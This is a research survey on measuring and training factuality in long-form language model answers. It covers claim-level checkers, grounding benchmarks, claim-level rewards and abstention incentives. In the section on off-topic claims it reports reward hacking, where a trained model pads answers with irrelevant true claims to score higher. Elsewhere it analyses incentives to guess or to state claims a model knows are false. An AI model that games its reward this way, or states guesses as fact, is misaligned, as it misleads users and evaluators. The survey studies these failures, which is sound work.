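Precision is also comparable between models only when their answers are the same length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were supported at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. They found little sign that early mistakes lead to later ones, which Min and colleagues had suggested. When they put a factual error into the first sentence and let the model continue, 91.2% of the later claims were supported, compared with 90.8% without the error. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it covered several, which suggests that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them.

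### How well the automatic checkers agree with people

Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one biography, so they built an automatic version of FActScore. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. For ChatGPT, people found 58.3% of the claims supported, and the automatic version estimated 58.7%.

A checker can score an answer correctly even if many of its verdicts on single claims are wrong, because its mistakes can cancel out. Suppose half of an answer's 100 claims are supported. A checker that rejects ten supported claims and accepts ten unsupported ones reports 50%, although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model did. But ChatGPT overestimated the score because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, while the smaller model's mistakes cancelled out.

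Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore's and SAFE's verdicts on 786 claims from biographies with the majority view of three people who could search the whole internet. The table gives the agreement rate for each. The VeriScore figure comes from a separate test, in which Song and colleagues compared the verdicts of its final version with those of their own annotators. This kind of F1 measures how well two sets of verdicts match and does not depend on K.

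| Method | Evidence | What it changed | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Scores single claims instead of whole answers | 70% agreement |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | Rewrites claims to stand alone, filters out irrelevant ones and adds recall at K | 84% agreement |
| VeriScore | One Google search per claim | Extracts only checkable claims, using the sentences around them | F1 of 0.84 |

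The 70% for FActScore is consistent with the two-point error that Min and colleagues reported, because the two groups of annotators used different standards. Min and colleagues' annotators checked claims against Wikipedia, as FActScore does, while Zhao and colleagues' annotators could also accept facts missing from the subject's page. For example, one biography of Flaherty correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the claim because it checked only Flaherty's page, and the director's name is on the film's page.

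SAFE's wider search cost about 49 cents and took about 29 minutes per answer, compared with 2 cents and 40 seconds for FActScore. Zhao and colleagues' method checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only for the claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with people on 89% of claims, cost 7 cents per answer and took seven minutes. Zhao and colleagues think that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates, and that short extracts from search results sometimes mislead the judging model because they lack context.

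Song and colleagues also asked three raters whether VeriScore's or SAFE's list of claims had more checkable content and less uncheckable content. The raters preferred VeriScore's list 93% of the time. The comparison probably made SAFE look worse than it is, because Song and colleagues left out its filter for irrelevant claims to save time and money. They also distrust the filter because it removes claims worth checking along with irrelevant ones.

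VeriScore errs mostly by wrongly rejecting claims. An October 2026 audit by Amatya and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two human checkers. Where the checkers agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Faithfulness is simpler to check in one way, because the evidence comes with the request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a test with 1,719 human-written requests. Each comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document.

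A judge model first decides whether the answer addresses the request. If a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy given in a report, a model might write only that wind is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too". The report supports that, but the answer fails because it is too vague to be useful. The judge then decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The score is the share of answers that pass both checks. Jacovi and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because models tend to favor their own output.

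These scores look much lower than precision scores for the same quality of writing. If each answer contains 25 claims and each claim independently has a 98.5% chance of being supported, only about 69% of the answers are fully supported. The test also counts true additions against an answer, so the earlier answer about thunder would fail because of the sentence about hot air.

Jacovi and colleagues tested their judges on 402 answers that people had labelled. About 87% of these were faithful, so a judge could have reached 87% accuracy by accepting everything. The chosen judges rejected 5% to 17% of the faithful answers and accepted 32% to 56% of the unfaithful ones. If those error rates held for every model, the test would make models look more alike than they are. For example, a model with 90% faithful answers would score about 84%, and a model with 60% would score about 71%. *The FACTS Leaderboard*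 (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the test with better judges.

### Checking citations

When an answer cites its sources, a checker can measure citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to.

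Suppose an answer about thunder makes ten claims that need a source and has 12 citations. Nine of the citations support the claims they are attached to, and together they cover six of the claims. Citation precision is 9/12, or 75%, and citation recall is 6/10, or 60%. Both measures are necessary because an answer with one good citation and nine unsourced claims has perfect citation precision. Recall alone is not enough either, since it can be high when every retrieved page is cited after every sentence, which leaves the reader to work out which page is relevant.

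In Perplexity's biographies, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and on 37.6% of the sentences that it didn't, so having a citation didn't make a sentence more likely to be supported by Wikipedia. These results are for Perplexity as it was in early 2023, and they don't show whether the cited pages supported the sentences. In a separate audit of generative search engines, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the engines copied incorrect search results and wrote text that was irrelevant to the question.

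Even perfect citations don't show that a model used its sources. Krishna and colleagues tested whether their system used its retrieved documents by replacing them with random Wikipedia paragraphs. Its ROUGE-L score hardly changed, from 24.4 to 24.2. People preferred the answers written with the real documents 40% of the time and those written with random ones 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. The system had evidently learned to answer without using the documents it retrieved. Researchers can run this check on any system that retrieves documents to detect a fault that citation precision and recall can't.

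### What the scores miss

A biography can be accurate and still leave out the main point. Min and colleagues give an example about Mary I of England in which the individual facts are right. It covers her parents, her removal from the line of succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but not how she returned to the succession and became queen. Its precision is high despite this omission, and recall at K wouldn't reveal it either, because any other supported facts would count just as much towards K.

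Measuring omissions requires a list of what an answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model each list the required and optional points for a question, then had a third model merge the lists. An answer that misses any required point scores 0.8 times the share of required points it covers. One that covers them all scores 0.8, plus up to 0.2 for optional points. If a list for Mary I had four required points and the answer covered three, it would score 0.6, however many other facts it included. If both models leave out a point, it won't be on the list, and an answer won't lose marks for omitting it.

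People can write the lists instead, as they did for the image questions in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradicting the facts in 57.3%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. The share of answers that did both was almost the same for the two models, at 46.1% and 44.1%, so that score alone would not have shown that Gemini 3 Pro made false statements more often and GPT-5 left out essential facts more often.

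Claim scores also don't capture misleading emphasis, since every claim counts equally. If an answer about cleaning a bathroom makes 19 true claims and then says it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, its precision is 95%. An answer with perfect precision can still mislead by leaving something out, such as the failed replications in Menick and colleagues' example.

The opposite mistake is to mark down a true claim because the search didn't find evidence for it. Song and colleagues looked at 40 claims that VeriScore had rejected in answers to ELI5 questions and continuations of non-fiction books. The search results didn't directly contradict any of them. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868. The search results didn't mention the animals and the period together, and Song and colleagues couldn't confirm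 or refute the claim.

This problem is worst for explanations. Claims from FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words, whereas claims from ELI5 answers averaged 12, because an explanation often connects facts. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. Splitting this sentence would lose the part that needs checking, because a checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether one strengthened the other. These methods are therefore most reliable for biographies, where most of the testing took place, and less reliable for the "why" and "how" questions that make up much of long-form question answering.

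A false claim can also pass if the evidence repeats it, as some web pages do with the proverb about lightning.

### How leading models score

The table gives Cheng and colleagues' results from December 2025 on the second version of FACTS Grounding, with 95% confidence intervals. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, ran the models on the public requests and on private ones that developers can't see, and automatic judges marked the answers. The last column averages this test with three others, which cover questions about images, short questions answered from memory and questions answered with a search tool.

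| Model | Faithful to the document | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 51.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 49.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 52.0 |

These scores are from the end of 2025, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all released newer models since. Among the models tested, newer ones were not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average but was less faithful than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 was almost 20 points behind GPT-5. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came last of the eight on this test, although it scored 74.8 on questions answered with a search tool, close to GPT-5's 77.7. Google researchers built the test, and Google's models took three of the top four places,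 which is a reason to check the results against another group's test.

When a model answers without a supplied document, its factuality score depends heavily on the type of question. Song and colleagues (2024) compared 16 models on 50 prompts of each type. GPT-4o had the best average VeriScore, 66.5. It scored 86.7 on LongFact, 71.7 on ELI5, 61.4 on questions from a history forum and 56.7 on biographies.

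Researchers use different settings even on the same set of prompts. *FactAlign* (2024) reports LongFact results with K at 100, prompts that ask for as many details and examples as possible, and Wikipedia in place of Google. Switching to Wikipedia made little difference, as the counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. The request for detail probably matters more, since Zhao and colleagues found that precision fell as answers got longer, while F1 at 100 rises with each supported claim up to the hundredth.

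## Do rewards for single claims work better than preferences between whole answers?

Researchers can train a model with a program that scores its answers claim by claim. This could fix two weaknesses of preferences between whole answers. A preference doesn't identify which sentence was wrong, and raters miss most factual errors. Several teams report large gains, first with human labels for single sentences and later with automatic checks. But when Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five of the methods in October 2026, they found almost no gain over the starting model, although they trained for less time than the original teams.

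### People who mark errors sentence by sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in an answer instead of choosing between two answers. The questions were ambiguous, such as when the French joined the American Revolution, and the model answered from Wikipedia passages it was given. Good answers averaged about 65 words. Workers marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then any that was wrong or unsupported by the passages, and noted whether the answer left anything out. The factual labels therefore measure faithfulness to the passages. Marking one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers to the same question.

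Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a factuality reward model to label each sentence +1 or −1. A relevance model labeled parts of sentences the same way. A third model, trained on comparisons, gave the whole answer one score for completeness. The total reward weighted factuality at 0.5 and the other two at 0.3 each.

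Their example is an answer to the question "Does water boil quicker at high altitudes?" It wrongly says that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, a total of −0.2. The second gets 0.3 and 0.5, and the answer also gets 0.3 for completeness. A reward model trained on preferences gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which discourages the true sentence along with the false one.

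They compared reinforcement learning on these rewards with reinforcement learning on preferences from the same workers. Both started from T5-large, a small Google model that had been trained to imitate 1,000 human answers. The factuality reward model accepted 74.9% of sentences after imitation alone, 78.1% after preference training and 81.6% after training on the separate rewards. A model tends to do well on the measure used to train it, so the human evaluation is better evidence. Workers marked errors in 200 test answers and found the fewest factual errors after training on the separate rewards. Preference training had also greatly reduced factual errors, but it had added irrelevant and repetitive text.

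Compared with answers from preference training, workers judged the answers from the separate rewards more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19. They preferred them overall in 61 cases and the preference-trained answers in 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So marking errors clearly improved the qualities that workers marked, but it's unclear whether people liked the answers more overall.

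The labels were also easier to learn from. On pairs of answers, the completeness model predicted the workers' verdicts 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. Workers evidently agree more on a narrow question than on which answer is better overall.

Each reward has to be balanced by the others. When Wu and colleagues removed the factuality reward, the model answered more directly but made up more, and the share of accepted sentences fell to 64.0%, below its level before reinforcement learning. When they removed the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. The workers had an unusually easy job, because they marked short answers with the evidence in front of them. Without passages, workers marking sentences would probably miss many of the errors that other raters miss.

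### Automatic fact-checks in place of raters

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) replaced human raters with a program. Meta's Llama wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and the FActScore procedure calculated the share of claims in each biography that Wikipedia supported. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share became the preferred answer, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people provide up to 13,320 pairs, more than half as many as WebGPT's raters compared.

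Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no reference text. A program turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a model and groups the ones that match. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. This measures the model's confidence in its most common answer, but not whether that answer agrees with the claim. If a biography calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim scores 0.95.

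The test covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training set. Training on the FActScore pairs was the only method tested that gave more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than imitation alone on both kinds of question, though training on the confidence-score pairs came close. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on FActScore pairs had a 58% lower error rate on biographies and a 40% lower rate on medical questions than Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. This comparison favors the new method, because each of its models trained on the kind of text it later wrote in the test, whereas Llama-2-chat is a general assistant, and because the same scoring procedure chose the training pairs and marked the results.

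These pairs still compare whole answers. If the preferred biography has nine true sentences and one false one, and the rejected biography has six true sentences and four false ones, DPO makes the false sentence in the preferred biography more likely and the six true ones in the rejected biography less likely. It therefore pushes seven of the 20 sentences in the wrong direction. *Mask-DPO* (2025) leaves those seven out of the training loss, so the language model learns only from the nine true sentences in the preferred biography and the four false ones in the rejected biography. The method relies on a model to label the sentences, and any labeling mistake pushes a sentence the wrong way or leaves out a useful one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which people preferred the less factual answer, by labeling each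 answer as factual or not.

FactAlign, by Huang and Chen (2024), uses KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, an answer counts as good if its F1 at 100 claims is higher than the model's own average. A second part of the loss applies the same idea to each sentence. The researchers repeat the process with new answers from the partly trained model. The published gain on LongFact for a 2-billion-parameter version was 24.8 points of F1 at 100.

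FLAME also uses fact-checked pairs, but Lin and colleagues mix them with pairs chosen for helpfulness.

### A reward that counts claims

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, so the fact-checker has to be fast. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running VeriScore's steps in parallel on 32 graphics processors.

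Their model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It first learned by imitation to reason at length before answering, and then trained on the following reward:

reward = S / (C + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

C is the number of claims in the answer, and S is the number that the search results support. In the last term, w is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. In the main version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1.

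The first term is almost the same as factual precision, but adding 1 to the number of claims makes it pay for length.

| Answer | Precision | First term |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, supported | 100% | 0.50 |
| 12 claims, 10 supported | 83% | 0.77 |
| 24 claims, 20 supported | 83% | 0.80 |
| The 12-claim answer plus ten true claims about something else | 91% | 0.87 |

The model therefore can't get a high reward by writing one safe sentence. The bonus for extra length is small once an answer has a dozen claims, and it can't exceed the answer's precision. A new claim raises the first term only if its chance of being supported exceeds the term's current value, which is 77% for the answer with 12 claims.

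The last row shows a weakness in the reward, because ten true but irrelevant claims add 0.10, exactly what the model can lose by making its answer less relevant. Chen and colleagues had seen such padding in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney, offered to provide information about immigration law, and then gave many correct facts about it.

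The experiments tested different versions of the reward on six sets of long-answer prompts. Precision and the claim counts come from VeriScore. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
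| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main version) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three terms, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three terms, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the best factuality scores had the worst win rate. Its answers contained more true statements, but many had little to do with the question. The main version's precision was about six points lower, but its win rate was above 50%.

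Chen and colleagues also trained the model with DPO on 3,700 fact-checked pairs. They kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 10% or less, because the more factual answer is often the shorter one and DPO would otherwise teach the model to write less. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as with reinforcement learning, but the win rate was 37.8%. This doesn't show that DPO is worse, because the pairs were chosen for precision alone, and reinforcement learning on precision alone also lost to the starting model. The relevance term accounts for about two thirds of the gap in win rate between DPO and the main version.

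No people checked the results. Chen and colleagues used different models for the reward and the evaluation, but both followed VeriScore's procedure, so a model that learned to exploit weaknesses in that procedure would also look better in the evaluation.

### Rewards that pay less for padding

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) replaces the count with a binary reward, which an answer gets only if a check against retrieved documents finds no errors. Adding true claims to an answer that already gets the full reward gains nothing, and each extra claim is another chance to lose it. If every claim has an independent 97% chance of passing, an answer with 20 claims gets the full reward about 54% of the time and one with 40 claims about 30% of the time. The reward therefore favors short answers, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model works against that. Luo and colleagues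 used this reward and a version of the VeriScore reward as baselines for their own method.

Another option is to reward only facts that belong in the answer. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the starting model write eight answers to each training question. They checked the answers' claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. During training, a program compares each new answer with the checklist. If the checklist has ten facts and an answer states six of them correctly, contradicts one and omits three, the answer gets 6/10 for recall and 6/7 for precision. A small reward model, trained on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, also scores every claim in the answer, including those not on the checklist.

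All the searching happens before training, so calculating the reward takes little compute. Padding can't raise the checklist scores, though padding with true statements can still raise the average from the small reward model. Li and colleagues add a penalty for length and a small contribution from an ordinary preference reward model. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and report the best balance of precision and recall on four long-answer tests, while rewards based on FActScore alone raised precision but lowered recall. The checklist can only contain facts that the starting model produced in one of eight attempts, so the method teaches a model to use more of what it already knows, not to learn new facts.

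Every automatic reward also depends on a checker that can make mistakes. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far to trust each verdict by removing the most relevant evidence and checking the claim again. If the claim's support score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the verdict depended on the evidence and gets a large weight. If the score only falls to 0.85, the checker probably relied on how plausible the claim sounded, and the verdict gets a small weight. In a pilot study with three checkers, verdicts that changed more when the evidence was removed were more often right. The weights then determine how strongly each verdict affects the words that state the claim.

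They report better factuality than with earlier rewards, but their tests used short questions and 3-billion-parameter models. They checked facts in the model's reasoning, with the relevant Wikipedia passages supplied. This kind of weighting is needed more for long answers, because the evidence is often missing, but nobody has shown that this version works on them.

### Five methods on one model

Each of these teams chose its own model, prompts and judge, so their gains aren't comparable. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt five methods in settings close to the originals. These were FLAME, FactAlign, the method of Chen and colleagues, and two methods designed for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH, which also give credit for declining to answer. They could not fully reproduce any of the five.

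| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, precision on biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign retrained, change in F1 at 100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, change in precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, change in precision on Alpaca Fact | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on short questions before and after | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
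| FAITH, average change in precision on short questions | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's biographies did better than in the original paper, but so did those from the standard training it was compared with. FLAME's advantage was 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6.

Amatya and colleagues left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, which partly explains the FactAlign result. Huang and Chen's own test without this data also showed a small loss. The model they released did improve slightly on its starting model. On 190 prompts, its F1 was 2.7 points higher, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

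KnowRL's result reproduced only because KnowRL leaves out questions the model declined when it calculates accuracy. Training raised the share of declined questions from 10% to 93%. Of 500 questions, the model got nine right before training and two after it.

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them with the same prompts, checker and judge. The table shows VeriScore precision and, in the last column, accuracy on TruthfulQA. For the third column, a language model removed claims irrelevant to the request.

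| Training | Biographies | Biographies, relevant claims only | Alpaca Fact | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 17.0% |

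FAITH seems to do better on biographies only because its answers were so short. Its imitation stage uses short answers as targets, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to three. The only other significant gain came from Chen and colleagues' method, which scored 1.7 points higher than the starting model in F1 on biographies, counting only relevant claims. That gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23.

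That method also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18 points, but the reward didn't cause the drop. Accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after the imitation stage, which taught the model to reason at length in a fixed format. On the long answers too, Amatya and colleagues found that the stage after imitation changed precision and F1 by less than three points for every method, whether by reinforcement learning or by training on answers collected in advance.

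### True claims that don't answer the question

When the trained model had little information about a person, it often wrote about something else. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward wrote that it had no information on him, explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the first term of the reward. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of these off-topic claims. They treat this as reward hacking, meaning that the model gets a higher reward without doing the task.

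The model clearly gets reward for irrelevant claims, but their experiment is weaker evidence that it learned to add them as a result. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers, which ranged up to about 46%. Its average reward also hardly changed during training. On Alpaca Fact, however, removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision by 15 points, more than for any other method. The original experiments are better evidence, since the win rate fell to 36.9% as the factuality scores reached their highest.

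The rewards and metrics both depend on VeriScore, so two of the researchers audited it. They each judged 300 claims from the tests without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time, and VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of those claims. Most of its mistakes were rejections of supported claims. If its error rates held for all claims, the starting model's precision of 35% on biographies would really be about 57%. This estimate is rough because the sample was balanced between accepted and rejected claims.

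This kind of error matters more in a training reward than in an evaluation score. A model trained with VeriScore as its reward loses reward for true claims that the search failed to support, and these claims are more likely to be about obscure subjects. The model may learn to favor easily found facts over useful ones.

The measurements were also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, VeriScore extracted the same list of claims less than half the time. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points, a larger change than any of the training methods produced. It also moved FLAME and the method of Chen and colleagues from slightly below the starting model to slightly above it, and the second method's gain was significant.

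### How much the reproduction settles

The strongest reason for caution is that the reproduction used much less training than the original. Chen and colleagues trained the whole network for about 3,700 steps, while the reproduction ran for 400 and trained only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one for this reason, and they say that with a tenth of the training, the run does not test the method itself. The other methods were also trained less than in their original papers. Each method got a single run on one 8-billion-parameter model, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs or whether a larger model would benefit more.

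The common test was also unfair to FLAME in one respect. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from Llama 2 70B. FLAME has a model imitate its own answers to avoid the mismatch this creates.

The researchers who ran the reproduction contacted the teams behind all five methods, and only FAITH's team had replied when they wrote their paper. That team supplied some missing training data and confirmed that it had lost the settings for one part of its system. Some differences between the original papers and the reproduction may therefore come from missing details that the other teams could provide.

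There is little independent evidence that fact-checked rewards work, though the reproduction doesn't show that they fail. The test could detect a change of 1.7 points, so a gain of 20 points would have been obvious if the shorter training had produced one. It's reasonable to believe that full training can raise VeriScore precision substantially, because Chen and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both found this. It's much less certain how much of that gain readers would notice as fewer false statements in a relevant answer.

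### What human preferences still add

Fact-checks are better than rater preferences for judging whether a claim is true, because a program can check every claim in thousands of answers. But a biography of Diego Suarez and a list of other garden designers would get the same fact-check score if all their claims were true, while any rater would notice the difference.

The methods that worked best on long answers all kept some form of preference. Wu and colleagues trained their completeness reward on comparisons. Chen and colleagues needed a judge's preference to stop the model from padding its answers, and Li and colleagues used a preference reward model to keep answers readable. In both of these last two studies, a model supplied the preference during training, so people contributed only indirectly.

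Preferences also help with explanations, where checkers overlook faulty connections and missing steps. A rater who compares two explanations of thunder can choose the clearer one but may be wrong about the physics.

Human time is probably best spent on judging relevance and completeness. In the audit, the two researchers agreed on a claim's relevance 84% of the time, slightly more often than on whether the evidence supported it. The language model that judged relevance was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward that relied on that model would penalize many relevant claims. A person could correct those mistakes by reading the question and the answer, without looking anything up.

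## Can a model learn to leave out or hedge what it does not know?

The model wrote that it had no information on Diego Suarez, then wrote about other garden designers. It could have stopped after the first statement, but Chen and colleagues' reward gave an answer with no claims a factuality score of zero, so the model scored higher by continuing.

A model abstains when it declines to answer, or leaves out a claim, because it lacks confidence. It learns to do this by imitation only if the demonstrations include abstentions where the model lacks knowledge, as the experiments with "I don't know" targets showed. It learns to do this by reinforcement learning only if abstaining sometimes gets a higher reward than guessing.

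### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of three points, it should answer above 75%. With no penalty, it should answer even when it can only guess.

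Ordinary preferences penalize false claims only when raters notice them. Suppose raters give one point for each claim they believe and take off two for each false claim they catch. If they caught every false claim, the model should make a claim only when it is more than 67% confident, to maximize its score. If they catch 30%, roughly what Hosking and colleagues' results implied for a single crowdworker, a false claim earns 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 1, or 0.1 points on average, so the model gains even by making a claim it knows to be false. False claims lower the average score only if raters catch more than a third of them, and even if raters catch 60%, the model gains by making any claim it is more than 44% confident in.

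*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, so they can score a plausible made-up answer above one that admits ignorance.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about the tests that developers use to compare models. They start with pretraining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. No pattern in other text helps predict a birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only guess.

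*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that pretraining leads to factual errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appeared. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but pretraining rewards it for matching its training text, in which people state birthdays.

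Later training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the case where c is zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails.

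In a post also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column applies a one-point penalty per error to OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

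Without a penalty for errors, the model that is wrong almost three times as often scores higher. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. But the more cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of one point per error it would have scored higher by declining them all.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the established tests and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is one point at 50%, three at 75% and nine at 90%. When the threshold is stated, a model can adjust to it, so a single model could be the best at every threshold, and researchers can check whether a model's error rate falls as the threshold rises. Otherwise, developers have to choose between fewer errors and more answers. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating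 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

The mathematics shows how a model should answer to get the highest score. It doesn't show how much these tests shaped any real model, and OpenAI evidently released one that was two points less accurate in exchange for far fewer errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related objection that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and training that rewards it for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. The later study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response to each is different.

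Another objection is that no scoring system can remove hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond to such arguments with the example of a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and avoids false statements by saying "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible if declining doesn't count as a hallucination, but such a program would be of little use to someone whose question it wasn't built to answer.

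In practice, the threshold helps only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. The same 2026 paper cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at this on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but they warn that reinforcement learning can disturb this match.

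### A reward for saying "I don't know"

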